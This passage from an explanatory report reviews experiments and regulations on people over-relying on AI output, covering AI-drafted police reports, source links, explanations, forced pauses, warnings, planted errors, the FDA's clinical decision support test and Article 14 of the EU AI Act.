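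Supervisors approved about 22% of both the AI drafts and the other reports, even though they rated the AI drafts as less complete. However, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in approval. If every report received the same number of ratings, only about 88 of the 354 ratings were of AI drafts, and about 19 of those were approvals. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would then be roughly 10 percentage points.

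A supervisor can judge completeness partly from experience. Someone who has read thousands of reports will notice that a witness's phone number is missing. Missing visual details, which Draft One cannot get from a transcript, are harder to spot. If a report doesn't mention that a suspect was sweating and kept looking at the door, the supervisor cannot tell from experience that those details were left out.

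The AI-drafted reports used longer words and were harder to read, but supervisors' ratings were not related to the text's complexity. Elaborate prose seems to have impressed these readers less than one might fear. In the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams says he has yet to see an officer get into trouble in cross-examination over a misspelled word. Wrong or missing facts cause the problems in court.

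Someone who reads only an AI-written report may miss its errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1299* describes an American immigration agent who reportedly used ChatGPT to write an account of a use of force. Body-camera footage released in a lawsuit reportedly contradicted the account.

None of these experiments gave experts and laypeople the same output to judge, so they cannot show how much expertise helps when nobody can check the output. The police study suggests that experience helps with some judgments, such as what a report should contain, but not with others, such as whether a particular sentence is true.

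### Experiments that give only some readers the source

If access to the raw data matters, people who can open the source should accept fewer errors than people who see the same output but cannot open the source. Two experiments with language models allow this comparison.

Two experiments varied what people saw with an AI's answers. In the experiment with Theta, some answers came with three links and others with none. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether claims were true. Some saw only the verdict and explanation of an early ChatGPT model, while others also saw the ten Wikipedia passages the model had used.

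| Experiment | What the AI provided | Wrong outputs accepted without the source | Wrong outputs accepted with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Si and colleagues | Verdict and explanation | 65% | 57% |

Over-reliance was lower with the source in all three comparisons, but still high. The difference in the study by Si and colleagues was not statistically significant. Each group had only 16 people, and each person saw about four or five wrong verdicts.

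The high rates in the experiment with Theta partly reflect the questions, which the researchers chose because most people got them wrong unaided. When Theta gave a bare answer without links, participants agreed with it more often if it was wrong (78.2%) than if it was right (67.2%), probably because many of them already believed the wrong answer.

Links also made people accept slightly more of the correct answers, so they did not simply make everyone more suspicious. Participants opened a link for only about 28% of the answers that had them. If unopened links had no effect, the overall drop of 10 percentage points would mean a drop of about 36 points when people opened one (10 ÷ 0.279), so sources may help a lot when people read them. This estimate would be wrong if merely seeing a link reassured or alarmed people, which the experiment can't rule out.

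People in the other study did read the passages, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim with them and 1.0 minute without. When the model was wrong, people who saw only the passages judged 54% of claims correctly, while those who also saw the model's verdict judged 43% correctly. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but it could also mean that people read a source differently once they have seen the model's verdict.

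### A false report with and without the video

An older experiment with a human-written report suggests the same thing. *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) used real body-camera footage of an officer hitting a drunk man with a baton. In the accompanying report, the officer claimed that the man had struck him first, and the researchers added a claim that the man carried a knife, but the footage showed neither.

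The 408 participants in the first experiment read the report, watched the footage, or did both. They then answered six questions, each with some answers that matched the report but not the footage. Their score was the number of questions on which they chose such an answer.

| Evidence | Average score (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| Report only | 3.5 |
| Report, then footage | 1.9 |
| Footage, then report | 2.3 |
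| Footage only | 0.3 |

People who had the footage picked up far fewer false details from the report, but they still picked up many more than people who never read it. The order made no significant difference, and a second experiment with 947 people gave similar scores. A manager who listens to a recording after reading a false AI summary might also believe some of the summary's false details.

Some of these answers may have been reasonable. A camera can miss a blow or a knife in a pocket, so a participant could believe the officer without misremembering the video. People may also treat a police officer's word differently from a program's output.

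*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) examines how errors in AI-generated reports affect readers. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained errors, and then took memory tests. The errors made their memory worse and changed how they saw the incident, especially among people who identified strongly with the police.

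The researchers tried two safeguards: watching the body-camera footage and actively looking for errors in the report. The article calls them "largely effective", while Spearing and colleagues describe "partial protection" in a conference abstract. Both descriptions fit the earlier result that footage reduces the influence of a false report without removing it.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that access to the source matters. But the people without access were never told that somebody had deleted a recording or blocked them from it. No one has tested whether knowing this would make them more careful, or whether they would soon stop thinking about it.

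### Memory as a substitute for the recording

Nabla defended deleting its audio partly by arguing that the doctor who reviews a note remembers the visit. The experiment by Spearing and colleagues weakens this argument, because reading a draft can alter the memory needed to correct it. The effect may be smaller for a doctor who reviews the note right after the visit, since the participants had read their summary a day earlier.

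People may also remember less about a report when the tool drafts it. On the Just Science podcast, Adams argues that a sergeant would remember a report better a year later if they had written it than if they had only read it. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, fears that an officer will tell a court that the AI wrote the report and he only signed it. Both draw on experience and on research on writing and recall, not on a test of what officers remember about their AI-drafted reports.

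People's impressions of the tool itself can also be unreliable. Adams and his team ran a randomised trial of Draft One and found that it saved no time on average, but about half the officers later said that it had saved them time. Adams attributes this to wishful thinking. Some officers could have been right, since time saved by some and lost by others could average out to zero. But a police chief who relied on the officers' impressions would have reached a different conclusion from one who looked at the measured times.

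### When people distrust what they cannot check

People reject some answers that they cannot check. Of the 308 participants in the experiment with Theta, 28 wrote that they had given a different answer from the AI's when it offered no explanation, and one of them called such answers "too hard to trust". When the answers had no links either, participants rejected 32.8% of the correct ones, compared with 21.8% of the correct answers that had an explanation. An AI that gave only answers, without explanations or links, would therefore lose trust even when it was correct.

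A warning from someone else can greatly reduce trust. Anderson, Jones and Strange (2025), in *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports*, gave 1,372 people an officer's written account of a shooting, in which he said the man had a knife. None of them saw the video. Some read that the police department had seen a knife in it, and others that the department had seen none. Trust in the officer's account, on a scale from 1 to 7, works out at about 5.8 in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

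People can become much more sceptical of a report without seeing any evidence against it if someone they trust has checked it and warns them. Readers of an AI summary rarely get such a warning, because someone must have compared the summary with the recording while the recording still existed.

Knowing how a report was written had less effect. Participants thought it much more reasonable for the officer to write his account before watching the footage than after. But those who learned that he had watched it first trusted his account no less. If people react to AI the same way, a notice that software wrote a report might make readers disapprove of the practice but not doubt the contents.

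People who distrust an author don't always doubt the author's claims, either. In the experiment with the baton, some participants learned that the police had fired the officer and that he faced an assault charge. Among those who only read his report, this lowered their opinion of him from 6.9 to 5.8 on a nine-point scale. But they picked up almost as many of his false details as people who knew only that the man had been arrested (3.4 compared with 3.6).

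People may recognize a model's weaker answers without being able to improve on them. On the multiple-choice questions in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and in 18% of cases they chose a different one. The model had been right on only 39% of those questions, well below its overall accuracy, so participants had picked out some of its weaker answers. But their replacements were right only 33% of the time, so they would have scored slightly higher by keeping the model's answers.

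Readers sometimes have good reason to doubt an output because it contradicts itself. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In the study by Si and colleagues, a contradiction was the most common reason given by people who saw only the AI's explanation and recognised that it was wrong. The specialist with the medical note would notice if it listed both a penicillin allergy and a prescription for amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, but the note would contain no contradiction if the tool had left out the allergy.

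## Designs and rules that reduce over-reliance

It is too late to change how the tool wrote a note once a specialist at another hospital is reading it. Remedies have to come earlier, when someone sets up the tool, when it displays its output, or when the first reader decides whether to accept it.

### Choosing settings deliberately

A vendor can leave a setting blank so that users must pick a value before the tool runs. This prevents users from keeping a default because they forgot to change it, but they may know too little to choose well. A social worker who has to choose between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, for example, would probably guess. In the search engine experiment, hardly any Google users switched to Bing when they had to pick, but far more kept it after trying it.

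Showing what each value does would help. Suppose a council has 200 old interviews that someone has already checked by hand, and 20 of them contain a real disclosure of self-harm.

| Threshold | Disclosures found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 of 20 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 14 of 20 | 6 |

The lower threshold finds four more disclosures and raises 24 more false alarms, or six for each extra disclosure. A crisis team would accept that, while an archive might not, and both can decide without understanding the score. Getting these counts requires checking 200 interviews, so it only makes sense for settings that change the results a lot.

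A tool can also let people edit the assumptions behind a single result. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which people could check and steer a data analysis better when the tool split it into editable subgoals and assumptions. For the immigration survey, such a tool might have listed the assumption that 999,996 is an income, and an analyst who saw it would have removed it.

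Another option is to set different defaults for different uses. Amazon recommends a face-matching threshold of 99% where accuracy is important, but its software starts at 80% for everyone. If developers had to state what the matches were for, a security application could start at 99%. This would help even inattentive users, who keep the default. It fails when people describe their use wrongly. For example, Draft One checks the incident type before it writes a report, but an officer can enter the wrong type.

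The best evidence for fitting defaults to people is indirect. In the Medicare study, patients with a badly matched default plan mostly kept it and took fewer drugs. That shows how much a good match can matter, but the finding may not apply to summary templates, which are very different from drug plans.

### Running several plausible settings

When several values for a setting are defensible, an analyst can run a multiverse analysis, which means trying them all and reporting the range of results. Suppose the council wants to know whether more clients mentioned self-harm this year than last year. The tool offers two models, and three thresholds seem reasonable. The table shows the change in the share of interviews flagged, in percentage points.

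| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3 | +2 |
| 0.6 | +2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +1 | −1 |

If the defaults are Model A and 0.5, a manager who looks only at the default result sees a three-point rise, the largest of the six results. The full table shows a range from a one-point fall to a three-point rise. It also shows that the rise shrinks as the threshold goes up, so somebody should read the passages that scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

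Four of the six results are positive, but this doesn't mean that a rise is 67% likely, because the six combinations are not a random sample and each result has its own sampling error. Whoever picks the settings can also widen or narrow the range of results.

An analyst should leave estimates out of the range if they come from settings that are wrong. The default air pollution estimate, for example, came from a calculation that stopped too early.

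Five settings with three values each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Running them all may be practical for a small table but not for hour-long recordings, and nobody would read 243 summaries. A worker could instead generate three summaries with different models and check any serious statement that appears in only one. This might have caught the invented suicidal ideation. But if all three models made the same mistake, their agreement could make things worse, as it did for the teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

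### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations often make people less likely to notice when an AI is wrong, though researchers had hoped they would help. This happened in the quiz with the fictional AI Theta.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the answer. They give the highlighted path in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues as a model example. Most explanations instead list the factors that weighed most in the AI's decision, which may describe its reasoning correctly without showing whether the decision is right. For example, knowing that an AI gave weight to a defendant's age does not tell a judge whether this defendant will reoffend.

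Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations and ask whether people and the AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five tests where the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had worked too.

This pattern may look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. They could easily have counted a borderline explanation as verifiable because it had worked. They also accept that verifiability is a matter of degree.

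A newer set of experiments, reported by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, fits the theory only partly. In the first, 27 people answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, so the explanation did not improve it. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

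Explanations worked much better with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, because people can check the answers by following an argument through the text. The AI answered 60% of these questions correctly.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
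| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations reduced both kinds of error, and people who saw them did better than the AI alone. The experts' explanations helped far less, even though readers could check them against the same text, so ease of checking can't fully explain the benefit. Each group had only 20 people, and even in the best group, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

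### Links to the raw data

Linking a claim to the relevant place in the raw data does what Fok and Weld ask for because it makes the claim quicker to check. In the court experiment, reviewers with linked quotations were faster and more accurate. In the quiz with Theta, links also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though people opened them for only about 28% of answers.

When Theta gave a bare answer in the quiz, adding links made people spend about 30 seconds longer on wrong answers and 11 seconds longer on correct ones, which is a sensible way to divide the extra time. However, links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 without links). Some of that confidence may have come from links they never opened.

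Kim and colleagues made sure that all the linked pages were real and relevant, but a chatbot's sources are sometimes not. An analysis tool has an advantage because the software can confirm that a linked moment exists in the recording, though guaranteeing that the passage supports the claim is much harder.

A link can also tell people what to look for. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 56 medical students and doctors looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with an AI recommendation, and six of the recommendations were wrong. Half the participants could open a card that named the region to inspect and the signs to look for there.

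When the AI was wrong, people who had the card looked back and forth between the AI's recommendation and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for 0.9 seconds longer. They rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2% for those without the card, but Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis.

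The share of wrong recommendations that people accepted without any recorded check fell from 37.5% to 31.0%. This is weak evidence of better checking, because opening the card counted as a check even if the person ignored the X-ray. The eye-movement data are better evidence, and they suggest that people looked harder but often reached the same conclusion.

Links from a tool's output to the source recording don't show what the output left out. They also stop working when somebody deletes the recording, so a tool that offers them needs a retention setting that keeps recordings for as long as people need to check the output.

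### Showing uncertainty

A tool can also express uncertainty in its answers. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that less certain wording lowers people's confidence in an answer. This helps only if the tool uses such wording for answers that are more likely to be wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing.

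In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, showing people probabilities, which are more precise than phrases, didn't clearly improve their decisions. On the LSAT questions, people who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its answer, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy was 47.0% with probabilities and 48.5% without. The groups were so small that any of these differences could be due to chance.

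On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities were right 60.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the software had automatically accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and kept the person's answer otherwise. People evidently made poor use of the probabilities. But this remedy takes decisions away from people and adds another threshold that someone would have to set.

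### Making people think first

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make people pause before they can accept an AI's answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

In the standard test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photos of meals and asked which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three forced pauses: they gave their own answer first, waited 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see the suggestion.

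| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The pauses cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points but hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time without a pause and 67% with one. The pauses may have caused some under-reliance, though the overall results are too close to confirm this.

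The benefit was also smaller for the full decision, which included choosing a replacement. Over-reliance was 30% without a pause and 26% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of pause. The button is the most interesting for software because it is a default that hides the AI's suggestion, and it takes less time than the other two.

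Participants rated the designs with a pause as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the others. People who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A vendor that picks its design by user ratings could therefore choose the one with which users miss the most AI errors.

Pauses also seem to help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it made significantly better decisions with a pause, while the others improved too little to rule out chance. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. In another study it cites, showing only part of the AI's solution reduced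 reliance on wrong answers, though showing the complete solution worked better.

Asking people for their own answer first does not always prevent over-reliance either. Participants in the drone simulation answered before the robot spoke, but still changed more than half of their answers when it disagreed. People who answer first can also rely on the AI too little. In the first puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, people answered alone and then saw the answer of an AI they were told had been right about 76% of the time. Their final answers were right only 50% of the time. If the AI was that good on these puzzles, they would have done much better by copying it. The more confident they were at the start, the less likely they were to adopt its answer.

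If a social worker had to write a full summary before seeing the AI's, the tool would save no time. Noting just the two or three most serious points from the visit beforehand would take a minute, and a suicide risk that appeared in the AI's summary but not on that list would then look odd.

### Warnings and training

A sentence warning that the AI can make mistakes is easy to add. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples as having more dark or more light cells. A fictional AI labelled each sample and was always wrong about one kind, which made up a sixth of the samples.

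| Experiment | Message | Wrong labels followed without it | Wrong labels followed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 students) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 29% | 13% |
| Second (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make errors | About 30% | 17% |
| Third (243 people online) | Same as in the second | 35% | 32% |

In the first two experiments, the warning roughly halved over-reliance. In the third, the wording from the second experiment made no significant difference while people were using the AI. People who sorted the samples alone made mistakes on only 4% of samples of the same kind, so both groups with the AI did far worse on these than they would have without it.

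Another group in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct and followed 20% of the wrong labels. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy. That may be right, but the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant.

In that experiment, people who read no message followed wrong labels most often, although they estimated the AI's error rate best, guessing 22% when it was 17%. They seem to have known that the AI made mistakes but not applied this to individual samples. The warnings did not make people noticeably worse at judging samples that the AI had labelled correctly, so there was no sign of under-reliance. But the samples were easy, and a warning could make people reject more correct labels in a task where they are less sure of themselves.

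The warning under ChatGPT's text box did not make medical students less likely to adopt its opinion in a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They asked 186 students to diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them a contrary opinion attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it.

There was little room for improvement, because the students already resisted the advice. The cases could also support either diagnosis, so changing a diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake. The trial is therefore weak evidence about over-reliance, but it makes it unlikely that this sentence has a large effect on people who have already committed to an answer.

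Companies may remove a warning even if it works. O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that companies have been dropping medical disclaimers. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told him that removing them increases use.

Training goes further than a warning, but it does not fully prevent over-reliance. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who got ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse about the cases than those who got error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

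### Planted errors and required edits

Planted errors can measure over-reliance as well as discourage it. Take the police department whose final reports contained 40 mistakes by the AI, but which had no drafts to show how many its officers had corrected. If it had planted 50 realistic errors and officers had missed 20, over-reliance would be about 40%, and the drafts would have contained roughly

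40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 errors

Planting errors to test how carefully people review AI output works only if those errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The squirrels that Axon's Draft One can optionally insert into reports are much easier to spot, so catching them would make officers look more careful than they are. The Federation of American Scientists also questions how well Axon's planted errors work, since they are unlike the mistakes an AI tends to make, and says their effectiveness needs testing.

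Realistic errors are harder to catch. The same memo describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced police officers edited reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text, and no real case depended on their work.

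An officer who misses a planted error like the knife could put a false statement into a criminal case, so the software would have to remove the error before anyone filed the report. Checking finished reports against the footage avoids this risk. Police in Boulder, Colorado, tried doing so every month.

Requiring edits seems a poorer idea. Draft One's optional minimum-edit rule forces officers to change a draft even if every word is right, so it makes them under-rely on accurate drafts. Asking people to write out corrections can also backfire. In the emissions experiment, it seemed to make people report fewer errors.

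Welzel and Vincent's writing program shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion, but doesn't require them to change it. In a test with only four people, it seemed to make them more aware of what they had copied. Being aware of copying also isn't the same as spotting a mistake, since a writer may copy a sentence because it is true.

### The FDA's independent-review test

Under US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a medical device. Software that supports a clinician's decisions does not count as a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision rather than replace it. The fourth criterion addresses over-reliance by requiring that the software be intended to let the professional independently review the basis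 of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A tool that fails this test remains a device under FDA oversight. The FDA explains how to pass in guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026. It recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, list the information the tool needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted data. A company may use another approach that meets the legal criterion.

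The FDA says that software for urgent decisions cannot escape regulation, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. That is plausible, although a time limit made little difference to over-reliance in the puzzle experiment. The law firm Covington points out that the guidance does not define "time-critical" (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA's examples give some idea. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may escape regulation, but software that predicts it for the next 24 hours does not.

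The test's main weakness is that it covers whether clinicians can review a recommendation, but over-reliance depends on whether they actually do so. Developers can put much of the required information in the labelling, which a busy doctor may never read. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether their design works for users.

The FDA's recommendations for passing the test do not mention default settings. A plain-language description of the algorithm might include a threshold, but the FDA does not ask companies to justify the default, show clinicians the current value or tell them if the hospital has changed it.

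### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

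These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The duties will apply to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to set out how providers can comply. A separate duty to support the AI literacy of staff already applies.

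Awareness is a modest goal that a provider might try to meet with a warning, and warnings have had mixed results. Vicente and Matute also complain that current laws do not define what adequate human supervision involves.

Article 14 sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. If each reviewer accepted 40% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would accept 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But reviewers comparing the same two similar faces would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

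Like the FDA's test, Article 14 does not mention default settings. It does not require a provider to justify a system's threshold, make users choose it or tell them when an automatic mode has changed it. A provider could argue that explaining a system's limits includes explaining its threshold, and a strict regulator might agree.
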